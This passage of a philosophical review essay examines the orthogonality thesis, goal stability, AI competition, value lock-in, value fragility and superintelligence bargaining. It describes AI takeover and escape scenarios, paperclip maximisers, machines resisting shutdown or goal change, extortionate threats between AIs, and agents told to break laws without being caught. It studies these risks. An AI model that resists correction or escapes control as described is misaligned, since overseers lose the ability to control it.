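Häggström replied within months, starting with the four options. He rules out the first by definition, because a superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability humans have. He rules out the fourth because, in AI theory, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine said it now cared about wetlands but kept making paperclips, its goal would still be to make paperclips.

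The remaining possibilities are that a superintelligence would not reflect on its final goal, or would not revise it. It would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, since choosing good means is a large part of being intelligent. How often it would reconsider its final goal is less clear. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more, but Häggström calls this wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design. On revision, he relies on goal-content integrity, the idea that the machine would judge any alternative goal by its current one and so would rarely switch except under threats or in bargains.

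He therefore agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and probably sometimes would. He disagrees with them about what would happen next.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also distinguishes two meanings of "accessible" in the AlphaGo+++ example. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so all 14 thoughts are weakly accessible to it. They may not all be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes it harder to believe false things. For example, a very intelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but will not believe it.

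Häggström reads the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, as a claim about the machine's own utility, which here is the number of Go games it wins. If the machine would win 1,000 games either way, killing everyone does not change its utility. By that measure the claim is false, and the machine is right to reject it.

This reply doesn't cover the whole list. One item, that world domination may involve suffering, is a prediction that a good forecaster would accept whatever its goal. The machine would probably also agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because inconsistent goals waste effort. It would accept that stabbing someone hurts them, but not that this is a reason to avoid it. Müller and Cannon are right that it would be strange if a superintelligence could have none of these thoughts, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't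 imply that it couldn't have them.

They disagreed with readers on LessWrong about the same point. One of the philosophers wrote that they interpreted the thesis to mean that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. A reader replied that agents can consider anything, and that the thesis is about what motivates them. Bostrom's wording supports the reader, because it pairs levels of intelligence with final goals and doesn't limit what an agent can think about.

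Another reader tried to show that a generally intelligent being could go through the list and behave just like the Go machine. In the reader's example, kidnappers have locked the whole of humanity in secret prisons and put you in a lifelike simulation, where the other "people" feel nothing. If white wins on a Go board in the simulation, everyone goes free, but if black wins, the kidnappers will torture everyone forever, including your children. You would happily bribe the simulated person playing black and do whatever it took to stay switched on. You would also want power over anyone who might affect the game, and wouldn't care whether your victory was honourable.

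You would still have your general intelligence while doing all this, so general intelligence alone doesn't prevent ruthlessness about Go. But you would be ruthless because you cared about the real people in the prisons. The reader answered that a Go machine needs no such motive, because it could simply not care about people, as someone playing the video game Breakout doesn't care about the coloured blocks. That is plausible, but it assumes that a mind with our full range of abilities could start out without caring about anyone, which is one of the things Müller and Cannon doubt.

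### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, saying he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of it that doesn't serve some goal. Even a paperclip maximiser that gives up its goal under threat does so because it reasons that this will lead to more paperclips. If he is right, both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

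Häggström thinks our willingness to change goals needn't be a sign of greater intelligence. It may come from confusion about what we want, which leads us to try one aim after another until something feels right. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know exactly what it wanted. His closest human comparison is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose of heroin.

The suggestion removes the ambiguity, but the ability to judge whether a goal is worthwhile could also serve a goal, namely having worthwhile goals. If instrumental intelligence includes that ability too, we can no longer tell whether an agent will question its goals just from knowing that it is instrumentally intelligent, and we still need a separate argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

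Häggström admits that his own argument has "a bit of circularity to it". He had told Lindenfors that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He was assuming that such a stable final goal is possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. The assumption would be false if his three metaethical conditions held, which he considers unlikely. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%.

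### Judging goals as a form of intelligence

Müller and Cannon treat reflection on goals as part of general intelligence, while Häggström treats it as one more means of achieving goals. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that evidence alone cannot settle what the word "intelligence" should cover. Like "health", it both describes something and evaluates it, so any definition reflects a view about which abilities are worth having.

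They call the common assumption that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has the "instrumentality thesis". On this assumption, being better at telling which goals are worth pursuing doesn't make someone more intelligent. We could instead count that ability as a form of intelligence and try to build machines that have it. Such machines could form their own opinion of the goals people gave them and might refuse to pursue some of them. Whether we should want machines that obey or machines that can dissent is, they argue, a question about our values.

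This is a good reason not to treat the instrumental definition as the only scientific one, but it gives us no reason to expect that a machine that plans very well will also judge goals well. The freedom to dissent also helps us only if the machine's judgement is good, since a machine that could refuse to make paperclips could also refuse to cure malaria.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also read Bostrom differently from Müller and Cannon. They take him to require that a superintelligence match or exceed what human intelligence achieves instrumentally, by whatever mixture of abilities, but not that it have general intelligence. On that reading, both premises would be about instrumental performance.

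Other writers define these terms differently. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for governing goals and "intelligence" for pursuing them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and doesn't require judging the goals. So if a machine turned a continent into paperclips, the same machine might lack general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, be intelligent but unwise in the vocabulary of *Architectural Wisdom*, and be generally intelligent by the last definition.

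Some disagreements about the nature of intelligence do lead to different predictions. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who think intelligence is a single, universal capacity with those who think there are many kinds, which can't be ranked on a common scale. The first group tends to regard superintelligence as the main danger, while the second expects various dangers in particular settings. If the second group is right, a machine that is superb at engineering might be hopeless at politics, and the premise that it would escape our control is less likely to be true under any definition of intelligence.

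### The argument without the word

We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by leaving out the word "intelligence":

1. People could build a machine that plans well enough, in enough areas of life, to escape their control.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal and keep it.

Both sentences are about the same machine, so no word can change meaning between them any longer. One of the two philosophers offered a similar version on LessWrong, after a reader pointed out that the argument needs only the claim that AI *could* escape control, not that it certainly would. The objection then became a claim about machines, that a system able to escape human control could not have just any goal, rather than a claim that the argument is invalid.

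A good question remains about the second sentence. A Go program never questions its goal, but it knows nothing except Go, so it is poor evidence about a planner that understands people, their reasons and itself. Such a planner would at some point encounter the question of whether its goal was worthwhile. The argument about frames implies that it could ask this question, but gives no reason to think it would be motivated to act on the answer. Häggström gives a reason why it usually wouldn't, assuming it has a definite final goal by which to judge. The same philosopher said that people who picture AI as instrumental intelligence need to give a more detailed account of that intelligence in the machines we are creating, not only in the theory of rational choice. This is a fair demand, and neither AIXI nor the paperclip maximiser meets it.

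A machine's late change of mind would also matter more for the fate of the universe than for ours. A LessWrong reader imagined, without believing it, a machine that destroys all life, fills galaxies with supercomputers to study Go, and 30 million years later notices that Go doesn't matter. That would be far too late for humanity, but probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would by then have covered only about 30 million of the 13.3 billion light years open to them, which is roughly a hundred-millionth of the reachable volume. If the probes also dropped the original goal, it would have shaped almost none of the reachable universe. A machine can cause human extinction by keeping a bad goal for a few years, but Bostrom's conclusion about the galaxies requires it to keep that goal for billions of years despite being able to reconsider it at any time.

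## Since 2022: whether one agent's values would settle the outcome

Premise 5 of Bostrom's argument is that one agent has control and no serious rivals. If several agents keep competing instead, the outcome may depend on which traits spread fastest, regardless of what anyone wanted. Bostrom described futures like this ten years before *Superintelligence*.

### Competition without a winner

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagined people who have moved their minds into computers and can copy themselves. Some love music, jokes and long conversations, while others do nothing but work. The workers earn more, buy more computing power and make more copies, until almost nobody is left who enjoys anything. He suggested that pastimes that take time and energy have survived among humans partly because they impress mates and allies, and that software minds might find more efficient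 ways to prove their quality. In another scenario, minds save money by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules until nothing conscious remains.

In these scenarios, the result can come about without anyone wanting it. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, a single power without rivals, that could restrain competition everywhere, because any smaller group that held back would lose ground to the rest. This paper presented such a power as the way to rescue human values, although the same kind of power is what makes a paperclip maximiser so dangerous.

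Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to companies and armies that use AI agents. Natural selection requires agents that vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and he thinks AIs will meet these conditions. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Once AIs design their successors, a generation may last minutes, and Hendrycks thinks the original designers' intentions will "quickly become irrelevant". Some developers may build altruistic AIs, but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

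A small advantage is enough if it lasts. If unscrupulous agents multiply faster by a fraction *s* in each generation, then:

odds after n generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of agents are unscrupulous and they multiply 5% faster than the scrupulous ones. The odds, meaning the number of unscrupulous agents divided by the number of scrupulous ones, then grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Unscrupulous agents make up half the population after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188. But if auditors shut down one in twenty unscrupulous agents each generation, the growth factor falls to 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and their share slowly shrinks. Hendrycks accepts that people can counteract this growth in this way. He recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining what AIs may do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

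Competition also puts more pressure on scruples than on final goals. A machine that wants flourishing lives can postpone creating them and spend its first million years expanding just as fast as a paperclip maximiser would. Bostrom's music lovers were more vulnerable to competition because they wanted their music immediately. Scruples can't be postponed either, so a machine's refusal to steal puts it at a disadvantage whenever stealing would help. Competition among very patient agents might therefore remove their scruples but leave some generous goals intact.

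The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote a reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, thinks the comparison with nature is wrong. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says today's AIs are more like farm animals than wild ones, since people decide which to copy and mostly choose obedient, helpful ones. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs in many directions, and he expects many AI users to do the same with AIs.

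In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Müller (not Cannon's co-author) and Szathmáry, with the AI researcher Steels, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. They find the comparison with farming less reassuring than Boudry does. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control cows. Imperfect attempts to wipe out an escaped AI would also favour the copies best at hiding, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

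Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than people without having become harder to control. This is a poor comparison, because a chess program has no information about anything but the board. His better example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code but people still set the tests that determine which agents reproduce. He thinks some AIs will probably reproduce in the wild one day, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final victory for either side.

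The disagreement is mostly about who will decide what gets copied. While people decide, the population of AIs will reflect what its users want, including those who want to evade filters or attack their enemies. If AIs take over designing and selecting other AIs with little oversight, the outcome Hendrycks describes becomes much more likely.

### How a goal might last for a trillion years

Competition can end if someone wins it. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI, argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it.

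Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much more thorough case in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Human regimes lose their original aims because founders die, successors disagree with them, officials disobey, subjects rebel and enemies invade. An institution run by AGI could avoid most of this. Its officials could be copies of one system that doesn't age and shares the institution's goals, and they could also serve as its army and police.

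The written goal also has to survive. Digital data can last far longer than the hardware that holds it, because a machine can keep many copies, compare them and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and the machine repairs them all at the end of the year. With three copies, a majority will be corrupt about once in 3,400 years. With 21 copies, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year, or roughly one in 30,000 over a trillion years.

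But an intact file that says "protect human flourishing" does little good if its readers gradually change their minds about what flourishing is. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore proposed preserving minds that can interpret the goal, such as detailed simulations of the founders' brains. The institution could restart such a mind from its stored original whenever a hard question came up, so no copy would run long enough to drift.

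They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military power backed an institution like this, it could probably pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claimed only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone would do it. The argument also doesn't depend on a machine seizing power, since governments could set up such an institution by treaty.

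Several things could break the lock-in:

- Developers might not know how to make an AGI that faithfully pursues the goal they give it. The institution might then preserve some other goal, or none for long.
- A powerful alien civilisation might interfere.
- The institution would eventually run out of usable energy.
- The locked-in values might themselves recommend a change.

Shared faults are a further danger, which the calculation about copies leaves out by assuming that copies fail independently. If one design flaw or one persuasive bad argument could corrupt every copy at once, adding copies wouldn't help. A shared fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of striking each year leaves the goal a 37% chance of lasting a billion years and practically no chance of lasting a trillion. It seems reasonable to expect digital minds to hold on to a goal far longer than any human institution has, but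 the figure of a trillion years requires confidence that nobody has overlooked a very rare kind of failure.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews a book in which the philosopher William MacAskill warns that immortal AIs could freeze somebody's values in place. Robin Hanson, an economist, objects that immortality doesn't guarantee that an AI will have power or keep the same values. Bacteria, thought until recently to be immortal, still compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and old software "consistently rots".

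Most of these examples are weaker than they look. A firm's values change partly because it keeps hiring new people, which the institution in "AGI and Lock-in" would not have to do. Old software usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, not because its code has. An institution that controlled its surroundings would have less of this problem, though it would still face situations its founders never imagined.

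Hanson's argument about power is stronger. He thinks one agent could gain lasting control only in the scenario from *Superintelligence*, where an AI rapidly outpaces everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. He also expects even a ruler of the whole Earth to meet expanding aliens in about a billion years. If so, "forever" is an exaggeration, but by then probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would have reached more than a million galaxies.

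He distinguishes lock-in by a ruler from a process in which competition in a stable universe settles on whichever values spread best, so that values stop changing without anyone having chosen them. Hanson nevertheless fears the ruler more, because he thinks a central power strong enough to regulate competition would lock in values much sooner than competition would. Bostrom's 2004 remedy therefore carries the risk he warned about in 2014. MacAskill partly concedes this in describing a "lock-in paradox", in which we have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

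### How nearly right is good enough?

If one set of values might last that long, it matters a great deal how close to perfect those values have to be. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future which doesn't inherit human morals in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his best-known example, a machine has nearly every human value except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it across the galaxies for as long as the stars lasted.

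Not every omission would do so much harm. If a machine didn't care about the taste of coffee, people could live very well without it. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, puts the general idea more cautiously, claiming that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The degree of optimisation matters. Two people who disagree slightly about what makes a good garden will plant similar gardens in a small yard, but if each of them could rearrange every atom in a galaxy, the results might have nothing in common.

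The post *On the fragility of values* points out that a complete set of values can still work after something is added to it. Suppose a machine maximises the sum of human welfare and paperclips. If it can make people very well off by giving up a few paperclips, it will, because that raises the sum. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is still trying to define them but fairly robust once they have been spelled out.

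This is right as long as welfare takes few resources. If using one galaxy for people adds 50 points to the machine's score and filling it with paperclips adds only one, the machine gives people the galaxy. But if every galaxy adds half a point when used for people and one point when filled with paperclips, the machine fills them all with paperclips, even though its goal fully and correctly includes human welfare.

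MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, extends the worry about fragility to futures that people control. The essay "No Easy Eutopia", written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. One reason is that the value of a future may be a product of many factors, such as how much of the available matter people use, what kinds of lives they create and how they treat artificial minds. Multiplication is much less forgiving than averaging:

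| Scores on each factor (0 to 1) | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, all 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Fifty factors, all 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Nine factors at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last row is Yudkowsky's point about boredom. The second row describes a civilisation that does well at everything and still misses more than 99% of what it could have achieved. Past societies thought they were decent while keeping slaves, so a rich and peaceful future might easily contain a moral disaster that hardly anyone noticed.

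In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum calls it a major mistake that the factors in this model can't fall below zero, since we can easily imagine futures that are worse than nothing. The objection is sound, but allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two terrible features would multiply to give a positive value. It would be better to subtract the bad parts of a future separately. The reviewer also thinks MacAskill understates his model's implications. With hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, and improving the future would then matter astronomically more than ensuring our survival.

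How narrow the target is depends on what we count as valuable. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the best use of a tonne of matter is 1,000 times better than a pleasant one, then a universe of pleasant lives has only 0.1% of the value it could have had. If value levels off once there are plenty of good lives, the same universe might have 99%. On the first view, the exact choice of values matters even more, but most well-meant goals, including ordinary human ones, would do little better than a paperclip maximiser's.

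### Aiming, and agreeing

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how likely people are to reach a near-best future when so few futures qualify. That rarity doesn't necessarily make such a future hard to reach. Very few ways of shaping a lump of metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a great future is possible if enough people aim for it. They think it is unlikely to come about by accident while people pursue other things, such as their own interests.

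A good future may be harder to reach by trial and error than a working aeroplane was. Engineers can see when an aeroplane crashes and build another, but people in a civilisation that misunderstood what makes life worth living might think it had succeeded and not notice the mistake.

People would aim at the same target if they came to share the correct moral view and were moved to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen. If there are moral truths, they might be so strange that nobody would care about them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. They put more hope in partial agreement followed by trade. Even a minority who wanted what is best might be able to get much of it by trading with people who cared about other things.

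Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a machine whose goal is flourishing lives control equal shares of 200 star systems. Half the systems are rich in iron, and the other half have planets that would suit people.

| Value of one system | Iron-rich | Habitable |
|---|---|---|
| To the paperclip machine | 10 | 1 |
| To the flourishing machine | 2 | 8 |

If each machine takes 50 systems of each kind, the paperclip machine gets 50 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 550 and the flourishing machine gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 500. If they then swap the systems they value less, the paperclip machine has all the iron and gets 1,000, while the flourishing machine has all the habitable planets and gets 800. War would be worse for both. If each had an even chance of winning and the fighting destroyed a fifth of the systems of each kind, their expected scores would be 440 and 400.

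After such a swap, neither machine's values alone have settled the outcome, and each machine gets more of what it wanted than an equal split would have given it. These gains disappear if the two goals require the same resources. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both value iron-rich systems at 10 and habitable ones at 1, so no exchange could help one without hurting the other. They could still agree to divide the systems to avoid a war, but each would get only its half. MacAskill's most demanding moral views raise the same problem, because anyone who wants the best possible use of every galaxy is competing with everyone else who wants galaxies.

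Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose that after the swap the paperclip machine demands 90 of the flourishing machine's 100 habitable systems. If the flourishing machine refuses, the paperclip machine will use ten of its own systems to create suffering, which the flourishing machine counts as −100 per system. Giving in leaves the flourishing machine with 10 × 8 = 80. If the threat is real, refusing leaves it with 800 − 1,000 = −200, which is worse than an empty universe. So it gives in and ends up much worse off than with the original equal split.

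The paperclip machine would lose 100 points by carrying out the threat, more than the 90 it was trying to gain, so it has to convince its victim that it would do so anyway. Threatening a victim known never to give in would be pointless, as in Häggström's example of blackmail. But misjudging the victim's resolve could be catastrophic, since producing suffering may take few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that threats could cancel the gains from trade or turn them into losses. Trade therefore works best where someone can enforce agreements and punish extortion, and an enforcer strong enough to do that must again have acceptable values.

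Since a singleton has nobody it needs to bargain with, any trade would have to come before the eventual winner was sure of winning and still bind the winner afterwards.

MacAskill has since argued against choosing a final destination at all. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, he said we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that if we lock in our best guesses, errors we can't yet see could become permanent. He also thought a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. On this view, we should want the first powerful agent to keep better futures open, which is itself a value someone would have to give it.

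### If others are already there

In his earlier argument, Bostrom treats alien rivals and the possibility that we live in a simulation as complications. They are the main subject of a later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), in which he argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. This host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, the makers of a simulation that we live in, superintelligences elsewhere in an infinite universe, or a god.

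The host might have norms, as neighbourhoods and nations do, and Bostrom thinks we should build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects them. He thinks this is prudent, because the host could affect things we care about, and he also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in your train compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, beings who surpass us in almost every other field probably know more about those too.

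Even beings too far away to reach us might have some influence. Suppose a distant civilisation can roughly predict how our superintelligence would behave, and decides to look after what we value only if our superintelligence would look after what that civilisation values. If our superintelligence cares about what happens there, and can work out that others reason this way, it has a reason to cooperate without exchanging a message.

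Whether a paperclip maximiser would go along with this depends on which paperclips it cares about. If it cares about the total number in existence, it might give up some local ones if it believed that distant civilisations would make more in return. A maximiser that cares only about paperclips in its own region would have nothing to gain from those civilisations, unless it thought it was in a simulation that someone could switch off.

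Bostrom suggests that the host would plausibly care less about what a new AI's goals are than about how cooperative it is. Its cooperativeness would depend partly on how it makes decisions and partly on whether its goals are "resource-satiable", meaning that a modest amount of matter can mostly satisfy them. He thinks human values are like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

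Such goals make bargains much easier. Suppose a machine with human values and a paperclip maximiser have equal chances of winning 100 galaxies, and one galaxy would give people 90% of the value they could get from all 100. If the two fight, people can expect 50% of the full value and the maximiser 50 galaxies. If they agree to give people one galaxy and the maximiser the other 99, both do far better. Bostrom says it might also be technically easier to give a superintelligence satiable goals than to align it fully with what people want.

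This changes his earlier picture quite a lot. A singleton that rules everything within reach of Earth would be supreme only locally, and what it wants most would matter less than how it treats others. But whether its goals are satiable is still a fact about its values, so the change is more about which features of a goal matter than about whether goals matter.

Bostrom now gives intelligence a larger role. He expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the cosmic norms and why it would be prudent to follow them. If the reasons for following them are prudential, intelligence may be enough to make it comply, whatever its final goal, but if they are moral, he says, it may comply only if it already has moral motives.

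All of this depends on beings nobody has observed. The LessWrong post *What can we say about the cosmic host?* asks whether the idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable, and finds that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. Even if a host exists, we would have to guess its norms, and a host that valued paperclips would have different norms from one that valued people. Norms that favour cooperation and modest needs are safer guesses than most, because they would suit many possible neighbours, including humans.

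## Since 2023: whether goals and abilities separate in minds that can be built

AIXI can serve almost any goal because it has unlimited computing power. Real machines don't, so they have to decide what is worth thinking about. An agent with exact beliefs about every combination of just 100 yes-or-no facts would need more than 10^30 probabilities, far more than any computer could store. Minds that people can build therefore rely on shortcuts, and since 2023 several writers have argued that these shortcuts tie an agent's goals to its abilities.

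Most of these writers accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But they doubt the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that giving an intelligent agent a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. They also doubt that a machine would keep its original goal after becoming much more intelligent.

### Land's opposite view

The philosopher Nick Land had already taken the position furthest from Bostrom's, in blog posts from about 2013 onwards. He objected to the idea that intelligence serves values that come from somewhere else. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage, which starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Land held that these drives are the only real purposes, not just means to other ends. In his view, nature has never produced a final goal except "through hypertrophy of an instrumental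 value", meaning that something useful grew in importance until creatures wanted it for its own sake. For example, a taste for sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people now enjoy sweetness even in drinks with no calories.

Pollack finds this account of where goals come from plausible, but he replies that if nature offers no higher purpose, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, including loving his neighbour. That seems right, because the origin of a goal doesn't limit what it can be. Land's account even suggests how a paperclip maximiser might arise. A machine that made paperclips to earn a profit might come to want them for their own sake, as people came to want sweetness.

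Land also argued that a thinking being should put greater intelligence above all its other goals. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he is opposed to killing now. Land imagined a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Land thought refusing this pill would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to trust his present judgement over a better one. A critic answered that Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values.

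A paperclip maximiser might well take Land's pill. Suppose each dose doubles the number of paperclips it can make but has a 10% chance of destroying its interest in paperclips. One dose multiplies its expected output by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it takes the dose, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. After ten doses its expected output is about 357 times what it was, but there is a 65% chance that it no longer cares about paperclips. A machine can therefore have a strong reason to protect its goal and still risk losing it for a big enough gain in ability. If it were patient and had no rivals, it would do better to look for a safer pill, as the critic suggested, because it would lose very little by waiting.

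*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that builds on Land's view, accepts that a superintelligence need not be kind to people, but argues that a goal like making paperclips would not survive for long among competing machines. To keep that goal, a machine would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, go on valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and reject changes that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, its rivals would be devoting all their resources to becoming more capable. The essay predicts that these rivals would win, so in the long run the surviving machines would mostly want more intelligence.

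Bostrom's figures for a computer built around a star allow a rough estimate of one of these disadvantages. If the machine used the equivalent of a million human brains just to decide what counts as a paperclip, that would take 10^23 of its 10^42 operations per second, or one part in 10^19. Rivals with an advantage that small would need around 10^19 generations to pull noticeably ahead, and at one generation a year, the stars would burn out long before then. The disadvantage would be much greater if the goal interfered with good design throughout the machine, as Christiano suspected it might, but the essay doesn't estimate how much greater.

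One commenter on the essay pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition also works against any intelligence whose benefits don't make up for the energy it uses. Once no new technologies or energy sources were left to discover, the most successful competitor might be a simple probe that copied itself and consumed whatever it found. Defenders of the essay replied that humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth and control most of its resources, and that a war between civilisations would reward good strategy. Intelligence has certainly helped in competition so far, but if it helps only while there is something left to discover, competition gives no general reason to expect machines that want intelligence for its own sake.

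The essay treats a singleton as the most serious problem for its view, because a machine that has eliminated its rivals no longer has to keep up with them. It answers that keeping power forever would be hard intellectual work, since the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own copies. But a paperclip maximiser could do all of this in order to make more paperclips.

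### What a general planner costs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more practical case in 2023, in *Orthogonality is expensive*. In many learning systems, the goal is not separate from the model of the world and the planner, although discussions of superintelligence often assume that it is, as in Hibbard's agents. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, trial and error gradually shapes a rule for what to do in each situation, and the goal shows up only in the habits the system has acquired.

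Habits take much less computation to use. A planner that has 30 options at each step and looks five steps ahead must compare 30^5, or 24.3 million, sequences for every decision. A system with stored habits gets its answer in a single pass. If learning the habits takes as much work as 10 billion comparisons, they save that much work after about 400 decisions. The system also doesn't need to learn facts about the world that don't affect its goal. But if its owner changes the goal after 100 decisions, most of the habits may be useless, and the planner would have been the better choice.

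Millidge connects this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no method can beat the others on every possible problem. Designers have to trade generality against efficiency, and a machine that can take any goal gives up much of its efficiency. He thinks the shape of this tradeoff will affect whether the future contains one general system, several, or many specialists.

However, it is the ability to change goals that takes so many resources, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't need it. It can store only the habits that help it make paperclips. One commenter pointed out that the orthogonality thesis requires only that for each goal there is some possible machine that pursues it, not that a single machine could pursue them all.

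Millidge's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that engineers will build the intelligence first and choose the goal later. If goals and abilities develop together during training, it may be too late to choose a goal by the time the machine is very capable. A machine that reshaped galaxies would also face many situations it had no habits for, so it would need to plan well even if its goal never changed.

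### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In her 2024 obliqueness thesis, Jessica Taylor rejects both Land's view and the strong form of orthogonality. She calls the position closest to Land's the "diagonality thesis", according to which final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. She also denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which don't change with it.

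Taylor's main argument starts from the premise that agents of low intelligence don't have perfectly consistent preferences, of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described, because these take too much computing power in a complicated world. But inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to avoid such losses by becoming more consistent. If so, the kind of preferences an agent has depends partly on its intelligence.

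Becoming consistent can change what an agent wants, even though wanting paperclips is as consistent as wanting staples. An agent that starts out inconsistent has to give something up, and consistency doesn't determine what. If the drinker stops preferring juice to tea, tea becomes the favourite. Dropping the preference for tea over coffee makes coffee the favourite instead, and dropping the preference for coffee over juice makes it juice. Three agents with the same inconsistent tastes could therefore become consistent and want different things, which is the kind of change without convergence that Taylor has in mind. An agent that began with one clear goal would have no such inconsistency to resolve.

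### One choice, two descriptions

Taylor also argues that we can often describe the same behaviour with different combinations of beliefs and values. For example, a trader can stock either umbrellas or ice cream, and she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Umbrellas are worth 4 to her if it rains and nothing if it is dry, while ice cream is worth 3 if it is dry and nothing if it rains. Another trader thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, a probability of 2/3, but values anything she gains in the rain half as much as the first trader does.

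| | Umbrellas (A) | Ice cream (B) |
|---|---|---|
| First trader | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Second trader | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |

Both traders stock umbrellas. The second trader's totals are the first trader's divided by 1.5, so the two would also make the same choice between any other goods. In general, we can multiply the weight of a possible world by any positive number and divide all the payoffs in that world by the same number. Each product of probability and utility then stays the same, apart from a constant factor from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

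Taylor infers that if greater intelligence changes beliefs, it is unlikely to leave values unchanged, because we can redescribe one as the other. She considers this argument weaker than her argument about consistency. It also assumes that the value of a gain can vary with the weather. Savage's theory instead assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every possible world, so that it can recover a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices.

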